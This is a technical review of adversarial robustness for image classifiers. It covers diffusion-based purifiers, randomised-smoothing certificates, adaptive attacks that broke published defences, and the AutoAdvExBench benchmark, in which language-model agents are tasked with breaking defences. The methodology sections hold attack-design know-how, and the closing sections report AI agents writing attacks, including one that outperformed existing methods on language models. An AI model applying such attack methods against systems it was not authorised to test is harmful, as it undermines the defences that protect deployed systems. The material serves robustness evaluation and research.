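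Wesego and Rooshenas show how much such a shortcut can overstate robustness. They attacked CLIPure, a 2025 purifier by other researchers that uses CLIP to optimise an image. Each update follows a gradient, so an exact attack needs second derivatives, as with GDMP's guidance. Standard software leaves these out by default, and the attack then becomes BPDA with the identity, even though it appears to differentiate through the loop. When Wesego and Rooshenas included the second derivatives, AutoAttack reduced CLIPure's accuracy from 91.1% to 0%, and that of a second version from 88.0% to 0%.

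TARO's own update treats the target as a constant. If the attack code also did this, it would lose the same information. When Wesego and Rooshenas removed this feature, robust accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.3% to 86.5%, but that test still used the one-step approximation.

Their results with the Euclidean norm give another reason to doubt the 88.3%. Against Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, TARO-2 kept only 69.2%. They attribute the drop to these changes being smoother and more spread out. But a change of length 0.5 fits within the 8/255 limit if it is spread evenly over as few as 255 of the image's 3,072 pixel values. Many of the successful Euclidean attacks were therefore probably also within the l-infinity budget, and the l-infinity attack missed them. Clipping those changes to 8/255 and testing the images again would check this with little computation.

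Results with the full gradient support the same conclusion. When AutoAttack differentiated through the whole loop, TARO-2's accuracy on 128 images was 71.1%, with a margin of error of about eight points. A hybrid version, TARO-2-AA, kept 87.5% accuracy. It adds a second network, trained on attacks, that estimates whether the difference between the input and the cleaned image looks like an attack. But AutoAttack was the weaker attack on both DiffPure and NADD, so running PGD for 200 steps with the full gradient would be a better test of both TARO-2 versions.

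The hybrid is also the only version with a result under the low-frequency attack that had cut DiffPure's accuracy to almost zero. It averaged 90.1% accuracy over three trials on 64 images, while a DiffPure-style purifier scored 0%. With so few images, the margin of error is about seven points. The result is encouraging but odd, because this attack has no limit on how much a pixel can change, yet it did no more damage than AutoAttack at 8/255. The attack may have struggled to optimise through TARO's loop. Images made against the DiffPure-style purifier were no more effective, since TARO-2-AA classified 94.7% of them correctly.

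### Comparison with adversarially trained classifiers

All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "200 × 20" means 200 attack steps with 20 averaged purifications at each.

| System | Classifier | Clean images | Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | WRN-70-16 | 91.9% | PGD, 200 × 20 | Exact | 47.7% |
| DiffPure with ADDT | WRN-28-10 | 89.9% | PGD, 200 × 20 | Probably exact | 55.8% |
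| NADD | WRN-28-10 | 90.2% | PGD, 200 × 20 | Exact | 59.5% |
| NADD | WRN-28-10 | 90.2% | AutoAttack | Exact | 71.1% |
| TARO-2 | WRN-28-10 | 93.4% | PGD, 20 × 20 | One-step approximation | 88.3% |
| TARO-2 | WRN-28-10 | 90.6% | AutoAttack | Full loop | 71.1% |
| TARO-2-AA | WRN-28-10 | 91.0% | AutoAttack | Full loop | 87.5% |
| Adversarial training, 2021 | WRN-28-10 | 87.5% | PGD | No purifier | 66.0% |
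| Adversarial training, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | AutoAttack | No purifier | 70.7% |

The first three rows give results under the same attack, and none of those purifiers reaches the 2021 classifier's 66.0%. The 2023 classifier was tested with AutoAttack, which is demanding for a classifier without randomness but lenient for a randomised purifier. Its 70.7% is therefore a stronger result than the 71.1% for NADD or TARO-2. Any progress in adversarial training since 2023 would widen the gap. Of the systems here, only TARO-2-AA might close it, but its figure comes from 128 images and the weaker kind of attack.

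Each team measured the robustness of its own purifier. Wesego and Rooshenas do list a BPDA result of 70.5% for ADBM, but that is 23 points above what Li and colleagues found when they attacked ADBM themselves. CLIPure's robustness fell to zero in an independent test that used the right gradient. Such a test could raise or lower TARO's results the most, because its best results depend most on the choice of attack.

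## Denoisers with a mathematical guarantee

Attack results such as NADD's 59.5% are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change to the input within a stated size alters the classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain certificates, and it works with any denoiser in front of any classifier. Some of the best results come from diffusion models like the one in DiffPure.

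### How randomised smoothing works

The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. With a denoiser D in front of the classifier f, each copy's vote is f(D(x + ε)), where x is the image and ε is the noise. The smoothed classifier is the ideal version of this system, with infinitely many votes.

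Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later work relies on. Suppose the top label wins each vote with probability at least p_A, and every other label has probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

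Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Testers count votes to get a statistical lower bound on p_A, then usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

For σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and a lower bound of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Establishing that bound with a 0.1% chance of error takes about 90,300 matching votes out of 100,000.

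The proof considers the worst network that fits the vote count. When the attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The defender knows only that the top label covers at least 90% of the original cloud. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie on the side towards which the attacker is moving, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The top label's probability then falls to

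Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, this is 75% for a change of length 0.3 and falls to 50% at length 0.64. No other network with the same 90% can go below these values.

This is why full access doesn't help the attacker inside the radius. An attacker with the weights and a perfect gradient could find the most harmful δ for the real network, but the calculation already allows for the most harmful δ against the worst possible network. Faulty gradients can't inflate the result, because certification doesn't use gradients. The attacker must still choose δ before the defender draws the noise, as in the usual white-box setting.

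For a linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues show that the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, that distance is 0.15/√10 (about 0.047) for the bare classifier and 0.15/√2 (about 0.106) with the averaging purifier. The successful attack, (−0.1, −0.1), has length 0.141, so it lies outside the certified radius.

The number of draws limits the certified radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With 100,000 draws and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, so a system with σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above about 1.9, however robust it is. With 10,000 draws, the limit is 1.6. Increasing σ raises the limit but also hides more of the image.

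### From trained denoisers to diffusion models

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 by training a ResNet-50 classifier on noisy images. An ordinary classifier performs poorly on images this noisy.

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser to go in front of it. At the same radius, this raised an ordinary ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4% to 33%. Certified accuracy was 31% when they trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers instead, as a customer of an online image service might have to. The paper calls these the white-box and black-box settings, referring to the defender's access to the classifier. The certificate holds in both settings even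 if the attacker has full access.

Denoised smoothing resembles the guided denoiser, but its network has to remove Gaussian noise that the defence itself adds and the attacker cannot control. The guided denoiser had to remove the attacker's noise, which an attacker who knew the denoiser could change.

Diffusion models are very good at this task. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used one without any further training. They find the time step t at which the model expects the right amount of noise, which satisfies

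σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

with σ converted to the model's pixel scale. They multiply the noisy image by √α_t, run the network once and pass its estimate of the clean image to an ordinary classifier. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 draws each, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method.

Running the network once worked better than DiffPure's approach of many random steps. The random steps produced sharper pictures but added details that weren't in the original, which sometimes changed what the picture showed. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise at each step, ran the network 35 times and raised one classifier's accuracy on heavily noised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%. However, certifying with it would take many more network runs.

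The headline accuracies at different radii come from systems with different noise levels. The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 is for σ = 0.25, and that system certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0. The 29.5% at a radius of 2.0 is for σ = 1.0, and that system reaches only 50.0% at a radius of 0.5. A defender has to choose one noise level or find a safe way to vary it.

### Certified results up to 2026

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each figure uses the best noise level for that radius, except in the row for Sun and colleagues.

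| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise, Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Trained denoiser, Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Noise level chosen for each image, Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
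| Classifier trained on difficult noise, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025). A denoiser that slightly misjudges the noise returns pictures unlike those the classifier trained on. They therefore use a step much like PGD to find the noise that makes the denoised picture hardest to classify, and train the classifier on the results. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is up to ten points. The fairest comparison is their own run of the earlier method, using a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images. That run scored 68% at a radius of 0.5, 49% at 1.5 and 39% at 2.0, so the new method gained only one point at 2.0.

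Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image. An attacker could try to change that choice, so a second smoothed network makes and certifies it. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. They report relative gains of 9% to 17% over an earlier adaptive method at three radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But their own run of the diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5 did better than their adaptive system at all three, certifying 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% of images. The adaptive system does better at a radius of 2.0, where it certifies 17.0% of images and the fixed one certifies none.

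Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, merge the denoiser and classifier into one network. They train it to give similar internal values to points on the same path between a noisy image and a clean one. On ImageNet, the combined network improved on diffusion denoisers by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, and it cut the computation needed for inference by a factor of 85.

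On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, use the diffusion model itself as the classifier and certify over 80% at a radius of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5. At 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues reach 46.6%.

Diffusion models still had an advantage in 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports better ImageNet results than every leading method in its comparison except those that use diffusion.

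### Small radii and the wrong norm

Kassis and colleagues left certified defences out of their attacks on diffusion purifiers. They argue that the guarantees hold only for small Euclidean changes and that certification needs thousands of draws per input. They also argue that an attack, such as their own low-frequency one, can exceed the certified radius and still be imperceptible.

The objection about size is strong. Cohen and colleagues note that a Euclidean change of 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixels by only eight brightness steps each. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value allows changes of length up to 1.74. Sun and colleagues certify a radius of 1.75, which covers that budget, for only 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

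Certified accuracy compares much better with accuracy under attack when both are measured at a small Euclidean distance. At a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues' attack left DiffPure with 70% to 78% accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that their system keeps over 70% accuracy against any attack within the same distance, including future ones.

The proof allows a small chance of error. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without randomness, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering the rate would take many more draws. The formula suggests that the increase would be modest. With 100,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. Doubling the number of draws would restore the original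 radius, but no number of draws makes the error zero.

### The cost of certifying an image

Even the standard number of draws is slow with a diffusion model. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* measured 25.6 minutes per ImageNet image for Carlini and colleagues' method. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take almost two and a half years on the same hardware. *DensePure* (2022) repeats the whole denoising process several times for each noisy copy and takes a vote. Lei and colleagues timed it at 52 minutes for one image. Certification is much faster on CIFAR-10, where Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing and 23 for their adaptive version.

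Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce computation by weakening the guarantee. They replace the certificate with a test that needs fewer classifier runs, and set its threshold using unlabelled clean images. In their ImageNet experiment, at a radius of only 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of inputs using 2,000 classifier runs per input. With their test, 56.1% passed using 51 runs per input, 50 of them to choose the label.

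The new guarantee is that, on average over many future inputs, at most 5% should both pass the test and have a prediction that the attacker has changed. It holds for any permitted change, but only if the clean images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. An attacker who can choose the clean image could pick one on which the defence fails, whereas an ordinary certificate applies to each image separately.

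### Why a few draws do not carry the guarantee

DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise before denoising, and the theorem allows f to be random. A vote over thousands of DiffPure runs could therefore have a certificate, although DiffPure's low noise level would limit the radius to about 0.5 with 10,000 draws. A single run has no such certificate, because the theorem covers only the most likely label, not the label from each draw.

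In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.9, an attack of length 0.5 is inside the certified radius but may reduce the top label's probability to 61%. A single draw could then be wrong 39% of the time, so an attacker would probably succeed within a few resubmissions.

Ten votes are too few to solve this. Even if all ten agree, the lower bound at the 0.1% error level is 0.501, which gives a radius of 0.0015, less than half of one brightness step. With nine votes, the bound is below one half, so there is no certificate.

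Smoothing can still make quick predictions if it is allowed to abstain. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns a label only when a statistical test shows a clear enough winner, so there is at most a 0.1% chance that it returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's. With 100 draws, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 110 seconds to certify one, and abstained on 12% of images. This protects against wrong answers inside the certified radius, but the user doesn't learn the radius for a particular image. An attacker can also make the vote close enough that the system often abstains.

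Some purifiers would not have the guarantee even with unlimited draws, because the proof requires the input to reach the network only through its noisy copy. The guidance in GDMP and MimicDiffusion gives the attacker another way to influence the output, which the noise does not cover. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies a guided purifier by also adding noise to the guidance and accounting for it in the proof.

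## Re-attacking published defences, by hand and with AI agents

Few purifiers and detectors come with a certificate, so the evidence for their robustness usually depends on how hard someone has tried to break them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers tested an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They also attacked thirteen defences recently published at leading conferences and got past all of them.

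"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes successful attacks on all thirteen of the published defences it covers. Tramèr et al. say that almost all of the thirteen papers had tried adaptive attacks, although their own case descriptions name three that had not. They picked one defence for each idea they wanted to illustrate, before they knew which would fail, so their result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. The researchers behind twelve of the defences replied, and all of them accepted that the attacks worked.

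### Designing an attack for one defence

The attacks used only known techniques. The original tests had lacked a method for choosing and checking them. Tramèr and colleagues describe their method case by case, including failed attempts.

The researchers first read each paper for reasons its test might have missed attacks that work, then read the code. One defence combined many small classifiers through an error-correcting code. Its software computed logarithms and exponentials that cancel mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. When the researchers removed these redundant steps and changed the loss, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn and restarting the attack brought it below 5%.

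The next task was to find a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. Such a loss is called consistent. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can reach the maximum without fooling the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues also kept every attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent, because a simple attack is easier to fix when it fails. One detector rejected an image if random noise changed the classifier's prediction, or if an attack needed too many steps to change it. The original adaptive test summed four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial image that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the adversarial images.

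Finally, they checked that each attack had converged. A defence that trained several networks to disagree with one another had a reported accuracy of 48% at a budget of 0.01, under attacks that mostly ran for ten steps. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and more steps changed nothing because PGD could get no further from one start. Repeating the attack three times on each image cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original along the edge of the misclassified region, then reduced accuracy to 0%.

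### ME-Net: restarting is not averaging

ME-Net is a purifier that randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels and fills in the gaps. It treats the image as a matrix and assumes that a few simple patterns explain most of it, so the remaining pixels should be enough to rebuild the rest. The classifier trains on these rebuilt images.

The original paper tested ME-Net with black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. Its main white-box attack was PGD with identity BPDA, restarted several times to deal with the randomness. But each restart followed gradients computed from one random set of deleted pixels, and the gradients from the next set could point in a different direction. The two attacks the paper designed specifically for ME-Net did worse than this standard one, which suggested they were poor attacks.

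Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced ME-Net's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, which was 35% with ordinary training and 50% with adversarial training. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at every step of the attack, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same type of classifier keeps over 40% with adversarial training and no purifier, so ME-Net had made adversarial training less effective. As with thermometer encoding, the likely reason is that the training had used too weak an attack.

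They also found that the identity was not a fair substitute for the purifier, because one of the two filling-in methods returned the gappy image almost unchanged. Yet a more faithful substitute, which passed the gradient through the deletion step, did slightly worse than the identity.

Attacks on the classifier alone, with no purifier in front of it, could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. Most of the 15% therefore probably came from training the classifier on damaged images, and little from cleaning the image at test time. Nobody in the study computed the exact gradient through the filling-in step, so both figures could still be too high.

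### A detector attacked with the wrong loss

The other case is a detector that Tramèr and colleagues expected to withstand attack. It has one detector network per class, each trained adversarially to accept images of its own class and reject attacked images of the others. An ordinary classifier predicts a class, and the system rejects the image if that class's detector scores it too low. The networks are smooth, the design is simple, and the original paper attacked the whole system.

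The fault was in the loss. Write hᵢ for the score from class i's detector and y for the true class. Once the classifier was wrong, the original attack maximised

max_{i≠y} hᵢ(x′)

Suppose the true class is "cat", the classifier now labels the image "dog", and the system rejects images with detector scores below zero. The dog detector gives −1 and the lorry detector gives 2. The loss is already 2, and the attack raises it by increasing the lorry detector's score. But the system uses only the dog detector, which still rejects the image, so the loss can rise at every step without the attack getting any closer to success.

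Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class t in advance and maximised

z_t(x′) − max_{i≠t} zᵢ(x′), until the target leads by a small margin

h_t(x′), after that

where z gives the classifier's logits. This is close to the selective rule that later worked against other detectors. They ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best image. At a false-positive rate of 5%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 30% to 11%.

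A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack again raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which doesn't help if the true class's score rises just as much. A targeted loss cut accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

The new attack differed from the old one in two ways, the loss and the nine targets, and the study does not separate their effects. Most of the remaining accuracy is probably genuine, because doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only one more point, and the detectors' training gives a plausible reason for them to be robust.

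### What AutoAttack automates

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to prevent the more routine of these mistakes. It runs four attacks in turn with no settings for the tester to choose, so a tester who had used it on the disagreeing networks could not have stopped after ten steps. Two of the attacks are forms of PGD that use different losses and reduce their own step size when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

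But AutoAttack runs on the defended system without modifying it. The tester supplies a function that returns class scores, and standard software computes the gradient. If a purifier rounds its output, the gradient is zero and gives the three gradient-based attacks no direction to search in. Square Attack can still work, but a random purifier may mislead it. A version for randomised defences averages gradients, but averaging does not correct gradients that are wrong on every draw. Someone still has to write the substitute or the checkpointing code.

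AutoAttack does not account for the need to get an image past a detector. Its images are also likely to be easy to detect, and another of the thirteen defences, *The Odds are Odd*, illustrates why. This detector measures how far the predicted class leads another class, then measures the average lead after adding random noise to the image. It rejects the image if the lead shrinks too much.

Suppose the detector rejects an image if adding noise changes the lead by more than 2. An ordinary photo of a dog has a lead of 5 that noise reduces to 4, a difference of 1, so it passes. PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead after the classifier is fooled, and may produce a lead of 30 that noise reduces to 20, a difference of 10. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just over the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1 that noise turns into −3, a difference of 3.1. The detector catches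 both. AutoAttack contains attacks of both kinds.

An adaptive attacker can aim for the ordinary dog photo instead. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image x_t from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

so that the attacked image had ordinary scores, neither too confident nor too marginal. The paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255. Against this attack it was 17% with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught nothing, fewer than the clean images it rejects by mistake.

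AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded on two of them, where the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool can test defences comprehensively, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which is mainly about defences for language models, seems to take the opposite view, that algorithms that need little computation, such as PGD, break defences against adversarial examples far better than any human could. Both claims can be true, because no person could choose 3,072 pixel changes by hand, but in 2020 a person still had to decide which function the algorithm should optimise.

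### AutoAdvExBench

Language models that can run code might take over that part too. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave such agents published defences and asked them to produce adversarial images.

To collect the defences, they started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier narrowed these to about 10,000 on related topics, and the language model GPT-4o picked out 1,652 possible defences. Checking by hand left 211 that were clearly defences, had public code and were not near-copies of one another. Most of that code would not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it needed obsolete libraries or lacked instructions. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, including MagNet, the honeypot detector and several of the test-time purifiers that Croce and colleagues had attacked.

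They added 24 defences from a self-study course by Google. These use real ideas from the literature but were rewritten for the course to be short and easy to analyse.

For each defence, the agent gets the source code, a working setup for running it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It can also be given the paper, but that did not help. It must return modified versions of all 1,000 images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The scorer then runs the defence on the modified images, and the agent has broken the defence if accuracy is less than half the accuracy on clean images. There is no limit on time or attempts.

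Asking a model to write the whole attack at once never worked, even with eight tries. Carlini and colleagues therefore split the task into four stages: run the defence as a single function, make that function differentiable, take one gradient step to see whether the direction is useful, and extend this to many steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at the first stage, before computing any gradient, on 20 of the 51 research implementations. It completed the first stage on 31, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11.

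Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published higher scores in the conference version that July. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The earlier version is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving both 6 and 9 of the 51.)

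Old software accounts for part of the gap. Sixteen of the research defences use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. No agent in the March tests broke any of them, mainly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Without those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would rise from 21% to 31%, still well below its 54% on simplified code.

The scoring rule also puts the maximum score below 100%. The collection includes several adversarially trained classifiers, and on four of them the best agents' attacks left accuracy at 57% to 62%, while a "break" required accuracy below about 45%. These classifiers may be too robust for any attack to reach that threshold.

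### Agents and people on the same defences

The March 2025 results can be compared only roughly with researchers' attacks on the same defences, because the classifiers and settings differ in some cases.

| Defence | Clean accuracy in the benchmark | After the best agent's attack | After researchers' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 71.1% | 0.1% | about 0–1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | under 0.2% |
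| Self-supervised purification | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| "Weakness into a strength" detector | 49.1% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
| ADP | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | 94.0% | no working attack | under 0.5% |

When the agents succeeded, they did about as well as the researchers, but their failures were often complete. One such failure was on ADP, even though the researchers' attack needed only the gradient that standard software provides.

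Some benchmark entries are weak evidence about the defences themselves. The benchmark's copy of DISCO classified only 8.9% of clean images correctly, so it was barely working before any attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified some defences, and that an agent's success should not count as a definitive break.

Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, so the agents' training data may also have included the answers. Carlini and colleagues thought this unimportant because scores were low and giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly helped. That was reasonable in March 2025, but becomes less so as models get better at using such material.

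The July 2025 scores appear to be the latest for this benchmark and predate all the leading models of 2026, so they show only what agents could do in mid-2025. Work on language models suggests that agents have improved considerably since then. In *Claudini* (2026), a Claude-based agent developed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining ideas from those methods. New combinations of known methods also broke most of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study.

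### What cheap testing could change

A successful attack is easy to check because anyone can run the images through the original defence, count the errors and measure the changes to the images, without trusting the agent or understanding its code. In the March 2025 tests, the language model cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Designers could have an agent attack their defence before publishing, and reviewers could ask for this. It would probably catch many ordinary mistakes, such as stopping after ten steps, restarting instead of averaging, or leaving the purifier out of the gradient.

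The objection that no tool can test every defence is also weaker against agents than it was against AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks on everything. An agent can read the code, find that only one detector matters and write a new loss. The objection still applies to any particular agent, though. If designers revise a defence until a well-known agent stops breaking it, the result may resist little beyond the attacks that agent tends to try.

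An agent's failure to break a defence would still be weak evidence that the defence is robust. One agent in the benchmark could not differentiate a defence, so it wrote its own gradient, which returned the sum of the pixels. The code ran, but the attack failed. The errors that Kassis and colleagues found in diffusion code were far less obvious, and experienced researchers had missed them. A failed attack would be stronger evidence if the agent also made the checks a careful person would, such as comparing the gradient with measured slopes and confirming that a very large budget brings accuracy to zero.

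Automated testing would also need code that runs, and only 46 of the 211 selected papers had it. Better agents may be able to repair much of the remaining code, though a repaired defence may differ from the published one. People still have to decide what counts as a fair test, including how many times an attacker may resubmit an image and whether rejecting an attacked image is a success.

For diffusion purifiers, running the attack is a bigger obstacle than designing it. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image to attack DiffPure. At that rate, one complete attempt on the benchmark's 1,000 images would take twelve and a half days, and most of the attacks in the 2020 study took several attempts to get right.
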